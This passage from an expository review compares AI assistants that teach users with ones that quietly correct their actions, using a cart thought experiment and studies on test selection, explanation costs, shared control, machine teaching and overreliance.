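Lessons, like any help the user can see, take up the user's time and attention. *When not to help* (2025) simulates a person who alternates between familiar and unfamiliar decisions, and who loses interest in an adviser that gives unnecessary advice. The simulated person decided correctly 77 per cent of the time with no advice, 85 per cent with constant advice, and 91 per cent with a program that learned to hold back on familiar decisions. The simulation assumes the loss of interest, so these figures illustrate the harm of unnecessary advice but don't show how large it is for real people. Zhu and colleagues likewise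 made the program in their simulated maze weigh each hint against the downside of intervening.

People also make errors while they learn. These errors are more serious in a hospital, where a patient may be misdiagnosed, than with the cart, where they lose a few metres.

Communication is a burden if the assistant has a weak radio link or the user finds the explanation hard to follow. Both strategies also require computation: an assistant that steers repeats a small calculation with every push, while one that teaches may need a large calculation to find the shortest lesson that will work.

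Steering needs more upkeep than teaching. Somebody has to keep the software running on every cart and revise it when the cart gets new wheels or the user works out the truth alone. A user who has seen the demonstration must also relearn the cart when it changes, but can at least notice the change.

### A doctor who overrates a test

Noti and colleagues work out the choice in full for an assistant that can teach only by giving people practice. A doctor wants to estimate a patient's risk of a bacterial infection. An algorithm decides which tests the doctor runs, and the doctor interprets the results. The true risk is a weighted sum:

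y = b + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

Each x is a test result, rescaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1, and each a is the true weight of that test. The doctor uses weights h₁, h₂ and so on, which may be wrong, and assumes an average result for any test they don't run. If the doctor has the constant b right, their expected squared error is

error = Σ aᵢ² (tests not run) + Σ (aᵢ − hᵢ)² (tests run)

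If the doctor skips a test, the prediction omits aᵢxᵢ, and if they misread it, the prediction is off by (aᵢ − hᵢ)xᵢ. Because the test results are independent and average 0, when the total error is squared, the products of errors from different tests average 0 and only the squares of the individual errors remain.

Running a test therefore helps when aᵢ² is greater than (aᵢ − hᵢ)². Noti and colleagues call aᵢ² the test's *informativeness* and (aᵢ − hᵢ)² its *divergence*, which measures the gap between the doctor's belief and the truth. The test helps only if the doctor's weight has the same sign as the true weight and is less than twice as large. If it is more than twice as large, the doctor overreacts so much that they would do better without the result.

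In their example, the doctor greatly overrates the most informative of three tests:

| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Error if skipped | Error if run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

With all three tests, the error is 0.25 + 0 + 0.0025 = 0.2525. With only tests 2 and 3, it is 0.09 + 0 + 0.0025 = 0.0925, the lowest of the eight possible combinations. With no tests, it is 0.14. An algorithm that ordered every test because each one carries information would therefore make this doctor less accurate than one that ordered none.

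For a single patient, then, the algorithm should withhold the best test. This is steering, because the algorithm adapts the information to the doctor's false belief about test 1 instead of correcting that belief.

Now suppose the doctor sees more patients and learns a test's true weight after using it once. If the algorithm orders all three tests, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero after that. If it orders only tests 2 and 3, the doctor learns the weight of test 3, but skipping test 1 keeps the error from ever falling below 0.09.

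| Patients so far | Total error, all three tests | Total error, tests 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2525 | 0.0925 |
| 2 | 0.2525 | 0.1825 |
| 3 | 0.2525 | 0.2725 |

Teaching is ahead from the third patient. The lesson takes an extra 0.16 on the first patient and saves 0.09 on each later one, so by the break-even rule it needs 0.16/0.09, or about 1.8, later patients to make up the difference.

If the algorithm discounts the future, the two schedules are equally good when

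0.2525 = 0.0925 + 0.09 · δ / (1 − δ)

which gives δ = 0.64. A more patient algorithm should order all three tests, and a less patient one should order only tests 2 and 3.

These totals treat an error on one patient as interchangeable with an error on another. The first patient gets a much worse diagnosis so that later patients can get better ones, and no value of δ makes that patient better off.

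### Slow learners

Most doctors would need more than one patient to correct a weight. Noti and colleagues let a fraction w of the error in the doctor's weight remain after each use, so that w is 0 for the one-trial learner and close to 1 for a slow one. When two tests compete for one place, the algorithm should switch to the more informative test at a patience of

δ = (D − I) / (D − w²·I)

I is the difference in informativeness between the two tests, and D is the difference in divergence. If I is at least as large as D, the more informative test is the better choice at any level of patience.

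Skipping a test amounts to choosing a rival with no weight. For test 1, this makes I equal to 0.09 and D equal to 0.25, and the formula gives these results:

| Share of the doctor's error left after each use | Patience needed to order test 1 | Teaching ahead from patient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 3 |
| Half | 0.70 | 4 |
| Nine tenths | 0.90 | 14 |

Even a doctor who corrects only a tenth of the error each time is worth teaching if they will see 14 patients. The example favours teaching, because a doctor who never uses test 1 loses a lot of information.

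Noti and colleagues prove three general results. First, at least one optimal schedule orders the same tests for every patient, so there is no advantage in starting with familiar tests and introducing the difficult one later. If it is worth waiting one patient before introducing a test, it is also worth waiting another, so the algorithm should never introduce it. The mixed strategy in this model therefore teaches the doctor about some tests from the start and permanently works around the rest. Finding the best set is easy because the algorithm can score each test separately and choose those with the highest positive scores, up to any limit.

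According to the second theorem, if the doctor's speed of learning stays the same, a more patient algorithm chooses a set of tests that is at least as informative. Once patience passes some threshold below 1, the algorithm chooses the most informative set the limit allows. The third theorem gives the same result for faster learners when patience stays the same. A faster learner is one whose remaining error is never larger than a slower learner's and is smaller at some stage.

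The proofs assume that the doctor runs whatever tests the algorithm orders and that the work has no known end date. They also assume that using a test never moves the doctor's weight for it further from the true weight, that enough uses bring the two arbitrarily close, and that learning about one test doesn't change the doctor's beliefs about another. The main results require the algorithm to know the true weights, the doctor's weights and how fast the doctor learns, though Noti and colleagues separately bound the harm that errors in these estimates can do.

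A patient algorithm should teach everything only if the user will eventually learn everything through practice, which seems the model's most doubtful assumption. The model leaves out how doctors find out whether they were right. A doctor who seldom learns which patients really had an infection could overrate test 1 for years, and each use would then lose 0.16 without teaching the doctor anything.

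The algorithm also can't talk to the doctor. An assistant that could tell the doctor to lower the weight on test 1 from 0.8 to 0.3 might spare the first patient most of that error.

### Paying for each fact

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, study an assistant that can explain itself but incurs a penalty for each fact it conveys. In their main example, a robot searches a collapsed building while a commander outside follows its progress on an old map. The commander expects the robot to take a route that the collapse has blocked.

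The robot can report only the blocked passage, clear some rubble and take the route that now looks best on the commander's map. Or it can report the blocked passage and two new openings, and take the route that is actually best. The first option is mostly steering, because the robot adapts its behaviour to what the commander still wrongly believes.

The program chooses a plan and an explanation together:

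minimise |E| + α · (cost of the plan − cost of the best plan)

|E| is the number of facts in the explanation, and α sets how many facts the robot will explain to save one unit of cost. The plan must look like the best one to the commander after the explanation. When α is 0, the robot picks whichever plan needs the least explaining. When α is large enough, it picks its own best plan and the shortest explanation that justifies it.

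We can treat the average figures from the researchers' experiment as three options for one trip, but only as an illustration, because they come from different sets of maps.

| Plan | Facts to explain | Cost of plan | Total at α = 0.1 | Total at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| What the commander expects | 0 | 16 | 1.05 | 10.5 |

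At α = 0.1, the robot does what the commander expects and explains nothing, while at α = 1 it takes its best route and explains everything relevant. The compromise is the best option when α is between about 0.13 and 0.5.

This calculation counts only the present trip, but a corrected map would also help the commander on later trips. If the robot makes the same trip n times and explains only once, the loss from a poor plan recurs on every trip, which is the same as multiplying α by n. A robot with α at 0.1 should then conform for a single trip, compromise for two to four trips, and explain fully for six or more. At five trips, compromising and explaining fully are tied.

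Working out the explanation can also take a long time. Chakraborti and colleagues timed their program on six problems involving a Mars rover and a robot bartender. It took between 1 and 45 seconds when the person was wrong about two things, and between 53 seconds and 93 minutes when the person was wrong about ten. But the program needs to search only once for each problem, even if a designer later changes α.

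Twenty-seven people then played the commander in a game, each on 12 maps. They had to say whether the robot's route was the best one, and could ask for an explanation if they weren't sure. A right answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and asking for an explanation took off 5. Players asked for explanations about equally often for the robot's best routes and for the compromises, since both looked wrong on the old map, but the explanations for the compromises were shorter.

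When the robot took the expected route, players asked much less often, but still about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and to the effort of checking a route. Their formula includes neither, because it counts only what plans and explanations require of the robot. The players also seemed to fall into two groups, one much more cautious than the other, so a single α would probably suit few of them.

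*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) gives a later version of the formula, with a separate weight for each of three costs: the cost of the plan, the cost of communicating (including the user's difficulty in understanding), and a penalty for whatever still puzzles the user afterwards. With this penalty, the robot can leave something unexplained if the cost of explaining it is too high. Sreedharan and colleagues also note that the search in the 2019 version of the earlier work may produce more explanation than necessary.

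They add that some actions teach as a side effect. A commander who watches the robot open a door learns that it was unlocked, so the robot doesn't need to report it. The cart's demonstration could work the same way. If the push of 1 carries the cart the first two metres of a six-metre trip, the user has only four metres left, so the lesson has required little more than one extra push.

### Help that leaves room for mistakes

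The break-even rule treats teaching and steering as alternatives, but an assistant may be able to do some of both at once. Bragg and Brunskill, in *Fake It Till You Make It* (2020), call this *learning-compatible performance support*, meaning help with a task that also lets the user learn it or keep up their skill.

Their algorithm, Stochastic Q Bumpers, works rather like the bumpers on a bowling lane. It compares the user's action with an expert's:

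gap = Q*(s, expert's action) − Q*(s, user's action)

Q* is how well an action will actually turn out if an expert takes over afterward, while Q is how well the user expects it to turn out. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) implements the rule with a threshold. If the gap is below the threshold, the user's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the assistant may substitute the expert's action, with a probability that rises in proportion to the gap.

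In the cart example, the gap could be the number of metres by which the user would miss. Suppose the threshold is two metres and, above it, the probability of an override is a tenth of the gap. On a one-metre trip, the mistaken user pushes 1 and overshoots by a metre, and the assistant doesn't step in. On a six-metre trip, they would overshoot by six metres, so the assistant steps in 60 per cent of the time. The user therefore sees what the cart actually does on every one-metre trip and on 40 per cent of six-metre trips.

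If the assistant doesn't tell the user when it overrides them, the same push of 6 will sometimes move the cart six metres and sometimes twelve. The user could reasonably decide that the cart is unreliable and learn nothing about the number. A signal whenever the assistant steps in would help them disregard those trips.

Bragg and Brunskill report that the method greatly improved learning in several tasks, including a complex flight-control task, while still giving a high level of support. But Srivastava and colleagues point out that it assumes the learner uses *Q-learning*, an algorithm that improves its estimates of each action's value by trial and error. People may not learn this way. The method also needs nearly perfect values of Q*, which nobody has for many tasks.

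The method that Srivastava and colleagues propose instead does without a model of the learner. It looks for situations in which help makes the most difference:

learnability = expected score with help − expected score without help

The difference is small where the user already copes well and where the task is so hard that they do badly even with help. The assistant nudges the user towards situations between these extremes, where learnability is high, and then helps less so that they can see the effects of their own actions. For example, a racing driver who takes corners well from the usual line but can't recover after drifting wide would get more practice at recovering. The assistant chooses actions using a weighted sum of learnability and performance. The weights are another way to set how much present performance it will give up for learning.

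The researchers tried this with simulated students in Lunar Lander, and then with 60 people who practised parallel parking or racing in a driving simulator. Unaided skill improved up to seven times as much as when the assistant blended the driver's input with an expert's. People who practised with this assistance also had half as many collisions as those who practised alone. "Up to seven times" is the most favourable comparison, and a ratio can look impressive when the smaller gain is close to zero. Still, this is good evidence that an assistant can prevent some accidents during practice while preserving most of the learning.

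### Numbers that designers don't have

All of these rules need numbers that are hard to measure. The cart's rule needs the user's time and the penalty for steering in the same unit. Noti and colleagues' rule needs the doctor's beliefs and speed of learning, Chakraborti and colleagues' needs a penalty for each fact, and Bragg and Brunskill's needs the true value of every action. If a number is wrong, the rule can give a precise answer that is worse than a sensible guess.

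There is also little practical experience to draw on. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review, found nine works in which the assistant learned how to intervene and six in which it followed rules or thresholds. In each of the others, the assistant always gave one kind of help. The review concludes that researchers have made more progress on whether an assistant should act than on what kind of help it should give.

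Some of the missing numbers can come from records of what users did after getting help. Schmucker (2025) used student data to estimate the effects of different kinds of help, such as hints and definitions of key words. The help that most improved a second attempt at the same question was not always the best for later questions. An assistant with enough users can therefore measure the trade-off between present and future performance, at least within a study session.

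Users' questions can also reveal what they believe. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that waits for questions like "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" A language model identifies the object and the action, then checks the robot's records to see whether they include that type of object, whether the robot has located one, and whether something is preventing the action. The first mismatch shows where the user's beliefs differ from the robot's records, so the robot doesn't need a full model of the user. The robot may be the one that is wrong, and the user can correct some of its errors. This approach is limited in a mixed strategy because users ask only when something surprises them, and silent steering removes the surprises.

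Another reply is that a rough estimate is often enough. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) models a person who handles a series of cases, with the AI leading on some and the person working independently on others. Over 30 cases, the best possible policy, which tracked the person's mastery throughout, scored 0.351 more than one that accounted only for the current case, but only 0.008 more than the best schedule fixed in advance. Nearly all the benefit came from planning ahead rather than from monitoring the individual. To draw up that schedule, a designer would still need to know how people typically learn.

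The number of remaining cases mattered more. With one or five cases left, the best first step depended on the person's history. Someone used to AI-led work should continue with it, while someone used to independent work should usually continue with that. With 14 or 30 cases left, everyone should start with independent work. Precise estimates matter mainly near the break-even point. If that point is 15 trips, an assistant can be off by a factor of three in either direction and still make the right choice for a tourist who rides once and a commuter who rides every day.

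Whoever deploys the algorithm chooses δ, which sets how patient the assistant is. The best value depends on what the help is for, so it can't be settled by measurement. An emergency department and a training clinic could reasonably choose different values for the same doctor on the same day.

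## Robustness: what happens when the assistant is wrong or absent

The rules for choosing between teaching and steering mostly assume that the assistant knows what the user believes and how the cart moves, and that it will be there for the next trip. Each of these assumptions will eventually fail. A strategy that does slightly worse when they hold may still be the better choice if its failures are milder or easier to notice.

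### Correcting a user who is already right

The steering assistant halves every push because it has inferred that the user believes each unit of push moves the cart one metre. Suppose a friend has since told the user that each unit actually moves it two metres. The user pushes 3 to travel six metres, the assistant halves this to 1.5, and the cart stops at three metres. The user will probably conclude that the friend was wrong, because the cart seems to have moved one metre per unit. They go back to pushing 6, and the assistance has re-created the misconception it was designed to work around.

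An assistant that keeps updating its learner model avoids a permanent double correction, but it can end up chasing the user. Suppose every trip is six metres, and both the user and the assistant revise their estimates completely after each one:

| Trip | User's belief (metres per unit) | Assistant's estimate of that belief | User's push | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 m |
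| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 m |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 m |

The cart never stops at six metres. If either of them held still for long enough, the other would catch up.

The assistant may also be unable to tell that anything has changed, because a push of 3 could come from a well-informed user trying to go six metres or a mistaken one trying to go three.

Watching for longer helps, but the assistant also needs an accurate model of how beliefs lead to actions. In *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2023) simulated learners who had to find a key and open the matching door. Some learners could see only a few squares around them. A teaching program watched each learner in a small maze, inferred its goal and how far it could see, and chose a demonstration for a larger maze, with points deducted for length.

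The program chose better demonstrations than programs that ignored the individual once it had watched a whole episode. With only ten actions to go on, a version that assumed learners head efficiently for their goal often misread them, and it did significantly worse than a program that gave everyone the same demonstration, chosen to suit the average learner. A version that knew the learners' exact decision rule still did well with ten actions, so the problem was the combination of little evidence and a rough theory of behaviour. An assistant with both limitations would do better not to personalise its help.

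### Users who adapt to the help

Shared-control systems usually infer a person's goal by assuming that the person gives the same input with help as without it. *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024) tested this assumption. Twenty-four people used arrow keys to move a very fast ball and pop bubbles. In one version, the keys alone controlled the ball. In another, the ball followed the average of the person's input and the computer's. In a third, the computer moved the ball and used the keys only to guess which bubble the person wanted.

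People popped more bubbles with more help, but they also played differently. With averaged control, 10 of the 24 described giving only a general direction, compared with 3 under direct control. When the computer did all the moving, 10 described pressing keys more or less at random and 8 described hardly pressing any. Those key presses were the computer's only evidence of what the person wanted, so helping more made that evidence worse. The recorded input matched these accounts, as people changed direction less when they had more help.

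In a second experiment, 30 people guided a robot arm down onto one of two cups of sweets while the assistance pulled it towards points where there was no cup. They picked up a cup in 42 of their first 120 attempts, and everyone succeeded at least once in eight attempts. Their success rate rose slightly with practice. People can therefore overcome an assistant with the wrong goal, at least in a simple task. Nobody used the arm without interference, so the study doesn't show how much the bad assistance lowered their success rate.

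This makes steering safer than the double correction suggests. A cart user whose pushes of 3 keep falling short will find that 6 works, provided the assistant stays the same. But they will have learned how the cart and the assistant behave together, which won't help them when the assistant is off.

### Teaching someone whose beliefs are unknown

An unneeded lesson usually does less harm than an unneeded correction. A user who already knows how the cart behaves loses one push by watching a demonstration, but ends up three metres short if the assistant halves their push. SENSEI misdiagnosed its cooks almost half the time, but this did little harm because its tips were true anyway.

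But a teacher who misjudges the learner may choose examples that fail to correct the belief. *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta et al., 2019) studies a teacher who does not know the learner's *concept class*, the list of beliefs the learner is considering. It proves that if such a teacher has to choose every example in advance, the teacher must in general show every available example.

Their construction also works for loads on the cart. Suppose a load tips the cart if it exceeds a limit, and that three loads exceed the limit on height, weight and width by these amounts:

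| Load | Height | Weight | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Three other loads are their mirror images, below the limit by the same amounts, and don't tip the cart. A learner who looks only at height needs two examples, A and its mirror image, because these are closest to the limit on height. A learner who looks only at weight needs B and its mirror image. A teacher who doesn't know which measure the learner uses can't leave out any of the six. Without B, the learner who looks at weight has seen the cart tip only with loads of 2 and 3, may put the limit at 1.5, and would then wrongly judge B safe. With 100 measures, a teacher who doesn't know which one the learner uses needs 200 examples, while a teacher who knows still needs only two.

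The teacher does much better by quizzing the learner between examples. In Dasgupta and colleagues' method, the teacher finds every item the learner gets wrong and is most likely to teach the ones the learner has missed repeatedly. The average number of examples is at most

(1 + t · log₂(2m)) · (ln N + ln(1/p))

Here t is the size of the smallest teaching set for a teacher who knows the learner's concept class, m is the number of possible examples, N is the number of beliefs in the class, and p is the risk of failure the teacher accepts. With t at 2 and p at 5 per cent, the limit is about 227 examples when m and N are both a thousand, and about 720 when they are both a million. Both limits are far below the number of possible examples, but well above the two examples needed by a teacher who knows the class.

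The method also requires many quiz questions, because the teacher has to ask about every possible example. The researchers show that this is unavoidable, so they recommend the method for teaching machines rather than people. The cart case is easier because the user's belief is probably simple enough to find with one question.

A variant of the method supplies an answer only when the learner is unsure. This works in theory because the learner's list of possible beliefs always includes the truth, so when every remaining belief gives the same answer, that answer is right. The cart's user doesn't fit this assumption. They are sure that a push of 6 moves the cart six metres, so a teacher who waited for signs of doubt would never correct them.

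Quizzing also fails if the assistant marks the answers badly. *EduWild* (2026), which examines chatbots that teachers set up for their students, lists approving a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as diagnostic failures. It also lists explaining before asking what the student has tried and pitching the explanation at the wrong level.

### One lesson for many possible users

An assistant that can't ask faces much the same problem as a teacher with a mixed class, because its lesson has to work for every user it might have. Zhu, Liu and Lopes (2017), in *No Learner Left Behind*, calculated how many examples a class needs if everyone sees the same ones. Teaching everyone the exact truth is generally impossible, so they asked how many examples bring every learner close enough. For Bayesian learners who differ only in what they believe at the start, the answer is

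examples = (spread / (2 · tolerance) − 1) · stubbornness

rounded up, with a minimum of one if anyone needs teaching. The spread is the gap between the highest and lowest starting beliefs, the tolerance is the largest final error the teacher will accept, and the stubbornness is how many examples a learner's starting belief is worth to them.

Suppose users' starting beliefs about how far the cart moves per unit range from one to three metres, each belief carries as much weight as one demonstration, and the teacher wants everyone within 0.1 metres of the truth. The class then needs nine demonstrations (2/0.2 − 1), or four if the beliefs range only from 1.5 to 2.5 metres, regardless of the number of users.

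The same example shows the danger of exaggeration. A fake three-metre demonstration would correct a user whose initial estimate is one metre, but a user who starts with an estimate of three metres would keep it. Nine honest demonstrations bring both users within 0.1 metres of the truth, even if the assistant can't tell which user it has.

Splitting the class can reduce the total number of examples. Here, five groups with similar starting beliefs would need one example each, or five in all. But four of the groups would have to see a fake distance, so an honest teacher can't reduce the total this way.

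Teachers and learners who reason about each other also depend on sharing the same assumptions. Wang, Wang and Shafto (2020), in *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference*, extended Bayesian pedagogy to a series of examples, with both sides recalculating after each one. In most of their simulations, this learner approached the truth faster than an ordinary Bayesian learner. They then gave the teacher a mistaken idea of the learner's starting beliefs. The chance that the learner ended up with the truth fell roughly in a straight line as the mistake grew. From simulations with three or four possible beliefs, they conjecture that

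chance of success > 1 − gap / q

where the gap is the distance between the learner's real starting beliefs and the teacher's estimate of them, and q is the probability that, in the teacher's estimate, the learner first gives to the truth. With a gap of 0.05, the chance of success would be above 90 per cent if q is 0.5, but the formula promises only 50 per cent if q is 0.1. A low q is normal for a learner with a misconception, so the method is most fragile for the people who need it most.

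More examples don't fix these failures. Once the teacher calculates that the learner has understood, the examples stop being informative, and the learner can settle on a false belief. By contrast, an ordinary Bayesian learner eventually reaches the truth from any starting belief that doesn't rule it out. Wang and colleagues also varied how likely the teacher and the learner thought each example was under each belief. Some of these disagreements barely mattered, while others of similar size quickly ruined the lesson.

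### How much error the choice can absorb

An assistant choosing what to teach and what to work around doesn't need exact numbers if one option is clearly better. Noti and colleagues prove that their algorithm still chooses the better of two tests if their values differ by more than the combined possible error in both. If the difference is smaller, the algorithm may choose the wrong test, but the loss can't exceed that combined error.

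In the example, the first test has a true weight of 0.3 and the doctor gives it 0.8, so for a single patient the algorithm should skip it. The algorithm would wrongly order the test if it underestimated the doctor's weight by more than 0.2, or if it overestimated the true weight by more than 0.1. It can therefore tolerate twice as much error in its estimate of the doctor's weight as in its estimate of the true weight. For the third test, misjudging the doctor's weight by just over 0.05 would change the decision but add only 0.0075 to the expected squared error.

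Over many patients, the algorithm also has to estimate how fast the doctor learns. The harm from misjudging this is proportional to the square of the doctor's initial error, so a misjudgment hardly matters if the doctor is already nearly right. For the same reason, the harm is 100 times as large for the first test as for the third.

### When the assistant is wrong about the cart

Suppose new wheels make the cart move three metres per unit of push, but the assistant still assumes two. When a steered user pushes 6, the assistant applies 3, and the cart goes nine metres instead of the intended six. Telling the user "two metres per unit" leads to the same error, because the user then pushes 3. A demonstration works better than either, because when the assistant pushes 1, the user sees the cart roll three metres even though the assistant expected two.

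Users can recover from both errors if they can see where the cart stops. The steered user learns to push 4, which the assistant turns into 2, and the user who was taught the wrong number can work out the right one from the nine metres. Errors are more serious when people don't see the results, as with a doctor who seldom learns which patients had an infection. Mistaken steering then spoils each decision it affects, but switching off or updating the assistant stops the damage. A false lesson stays with the user after the session, and updating the software won't correct it.

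Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, planted factual errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. The 177 participants had a textbook and search engines, and could earn a small bonus by reporting problems. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), participants had about a 15 per cent chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30 per cent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 per cent for those who didn't.

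That is a large loss, but the study was quasi-experimental, and the researchers set the chatbot's error rate. The figures also cover only practice during the session, so they don't show how long the false beliefs lasted. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms in which reviewers found only five factual errors in 3,617 messages drafted by the tutoring model LearnLM. A careful tutor may rarely teach anything false, but most students will probably miss the errors it does make.

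### Whether knowledge helps people catch errors

Suppose the assistant displays the push it is about to apply for a six-metre trip, and the cart moves two metres per unit of push. If the assistant shows 5 by mistake, a user who knows this ratio can see that the cart will go ten metres, and can stop it. A user who believes the cart moves one metre per unit expects five metres, which looks nearly right. If the assistant correctly shows 3, the mistaken user expects the cart to stop three metres short and may override a good decision. In theory, a better internal model should help people both catch errors and leave correct actions alone.

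People often accept wrong advice and reject correct advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was wrong a quarter of the time. Participants rejected the advice in 30.5 per cent of trials, and it was correct in about two thirds of those cases. With one interface, they rejected 44 per cent of the wrong advice and 32 per cent of the correct advice. With another, the figures were 35 and 23 per cent. Richer interfaces changed how readily people followed the AI, but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

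*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that, on questions where the AI had low confidence, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the AI was right but produced no significant gain when it was wrong. People who answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers seemed less prone to overreliance, but they did 25 points worse than the first group on the questions where the AI was right.

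Some results suggest that knowing the subject protects people from an assistant's errors. In the chatbot study, errors did more damage to participants who knew less statistics. Some participants checked an answer only when it conflicted with what they already knew, which can't work for someone who knows little or has the wrong idea. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), question-answering teams that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one only 1.7 per cent of the time, although this rose above 10 per cent when two AIs agreed on the wrong answer. The 1.7 per cent figure is low partly because the AIs were often right on those questions too.

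Teaching users how an assistant works is different from teaching them the task, and it can leave more errors in their work. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI writing assistant that sometimes suggested text with spelling or grammar mistakes. Half watched a video on how to use the assistant, and half watched a longer one that also explained how it worked. The second group understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more errors. The researchers suggest that understanding the assistant may have made people trust it too much. An eight-person pilot had pointed the other way, so the effect needs replication.

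Rismani and colleagues also cite research on adaptive cruise control, in which drivers who understood the system's logic were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than drivers who only knew how to operate it. Understanding the logic may have helped because drivers could tell when the system was likely to fail. Knowing how a language model writes sentences, by contrast, doesn't help anyone spot a misspelled word.

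None of these studies taught the task to a random half of the participants and then showed everyone the same AI mistakes. That experiment would directly test whether teaching makes people better at supervising an assistant. It's reasonable to expect that it does, but so far there is only some correlational evidence for it.

### When the assistant is gone or the cart changes

Correcting a user's belief carries over to every trip on the same cart because the user works out each push from that belief, whereas correcting only a push leaves the next unaided trip as wrong as before.

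On a different cart, the comparison is less simple. The table shows how far each user travels when they want to go six metres:

| Metres the cart really moves per unit | Believes one, working alone | Believes two, working alone | Believes one, steered by an up-to-date assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

Without the assistant, the taught user does best on the original cart. On a cart that moves one metre per unit, the lesson leads the taught user to the wrong answer, and the untaught user gets it right by accident. Steering works on every cart as long as the assistant is there and someone has updated it. So teaching protects users who lose the assistant. When the world changes, steering protects them if the assistant's maintainers notice the change before users do.

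A lesson transfers further if it teaches the user how to find the number. A user who has learned to give any new cart a push of 1 and measure how far it rolls can handle all three carts. Transfer can still fail if the user doesn't recognise that an old lesson applies. For example, someone who has learned why eggs burst in a microwave may not think to pierce a potato. Transfer can also fail if the user knows the rule but can't apply it in time, like the pilot about to land.

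The UK classroom trial measured transfer directly. Students tutored by LearnLM, with human experts supervising its messages, did better on new topics than students who had a human tutor or only written hints. On the original topic, students tutored by LearnLM and by humans did about equally well. The trial shows that the way a tutor teaches can affect transfer, but it doesn't compare teaching with steering, because all three groups received some form of teaching. Regular help can also leave people worse at a task when they do it alone. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* describes a chatbot that helped people spot misinformation but may have weakened their ability to detect it themselves.

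People cope better with losing an assistant if they know it has gone. In Aronson and Short's bubble game, some players first tried the strategy they had used with a different level of help, then dropped it when they realised the controls had changed. A cart user who knows that the assistant halves their pushes can adjust in the same way, and a warning light when the assistant is off would save them the first miss. If the assistant has been halving their pushes secretly, the user has no reason to suspect it and is more likely to blame the cart.

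## Experiments that compare receiving answers with being taught

Researchers also test whether an assistant's help taught people anything by taking the assistant away. In a typical trial, one group practises a task with AI and another practises without it or with a different kind of help. Then everyone does similar tasks alone. This is the unaided test from the cart example, applied to fractions, school mathematics and code.

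These trials only loosely fit the debate between teaching and steering. Most compare direct answers with hints, explanations or no help. A direct answer is closer to the bare recommendation "push 3" than to a silently halved push. Few of the assistants diagnosed a false belief, and none then taught one group of users and steered another around the belief. So the trials can test whether receiving answers leaves people less able to work alone, but not what happens when an assistant works around a known misconception.

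What the group without AI did also matters in each experiment. People who practise and then see the right answer are being taught to some extent, so a trial that compares AI users with them is a demanding test of the AI.

### Fractions with answers on request

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems, and about half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the chatbot each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get a correct result. They then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone did the same last three problems alone.

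In both groups, people who answered wrongly saw the correct solution, and anyone could skip any problem. Pay didn't depend on answers and guessing carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

The table gives the average shares of the three final problems that people solved and skipped in each experiment.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
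|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 2. Fractions, better controlled | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one for skipping in Experiment 2 (p = 0.24).

The large gap in Experiment 1 is unreliable because of how the researchers excluded participants. They wanted to leave out people who couldn't do basic fractions, so they removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with the chatbot could solve three without knowing how to do fractions. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 26 per cent of the people without AI and only 3 per cent of those with it, which probably left more weak students in the AI group.

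By a rough calculation, if all the excluded people had scored zero on the final problems, the averages would be 0.55 with AI and 0.54 without. That assumption is too harsh, since some of them would surely have solved something, but the calculation still shows that Experiment 1 alone can't establish the size of the effect, or even that it exists.

Experiment 2 fixed the problem with a short test of three easy problems before anyone had AI. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed all three problems or the attention check, which removed about 12 per cent of one group and 13 per cent of the other. They also gave the people without AI a sidebar of worked solutions they had already seen, and took it away when the other group lost AI, so that both groups lost something. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (p = 0.019). It was 7 points among people who had solved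 all three easy problems.

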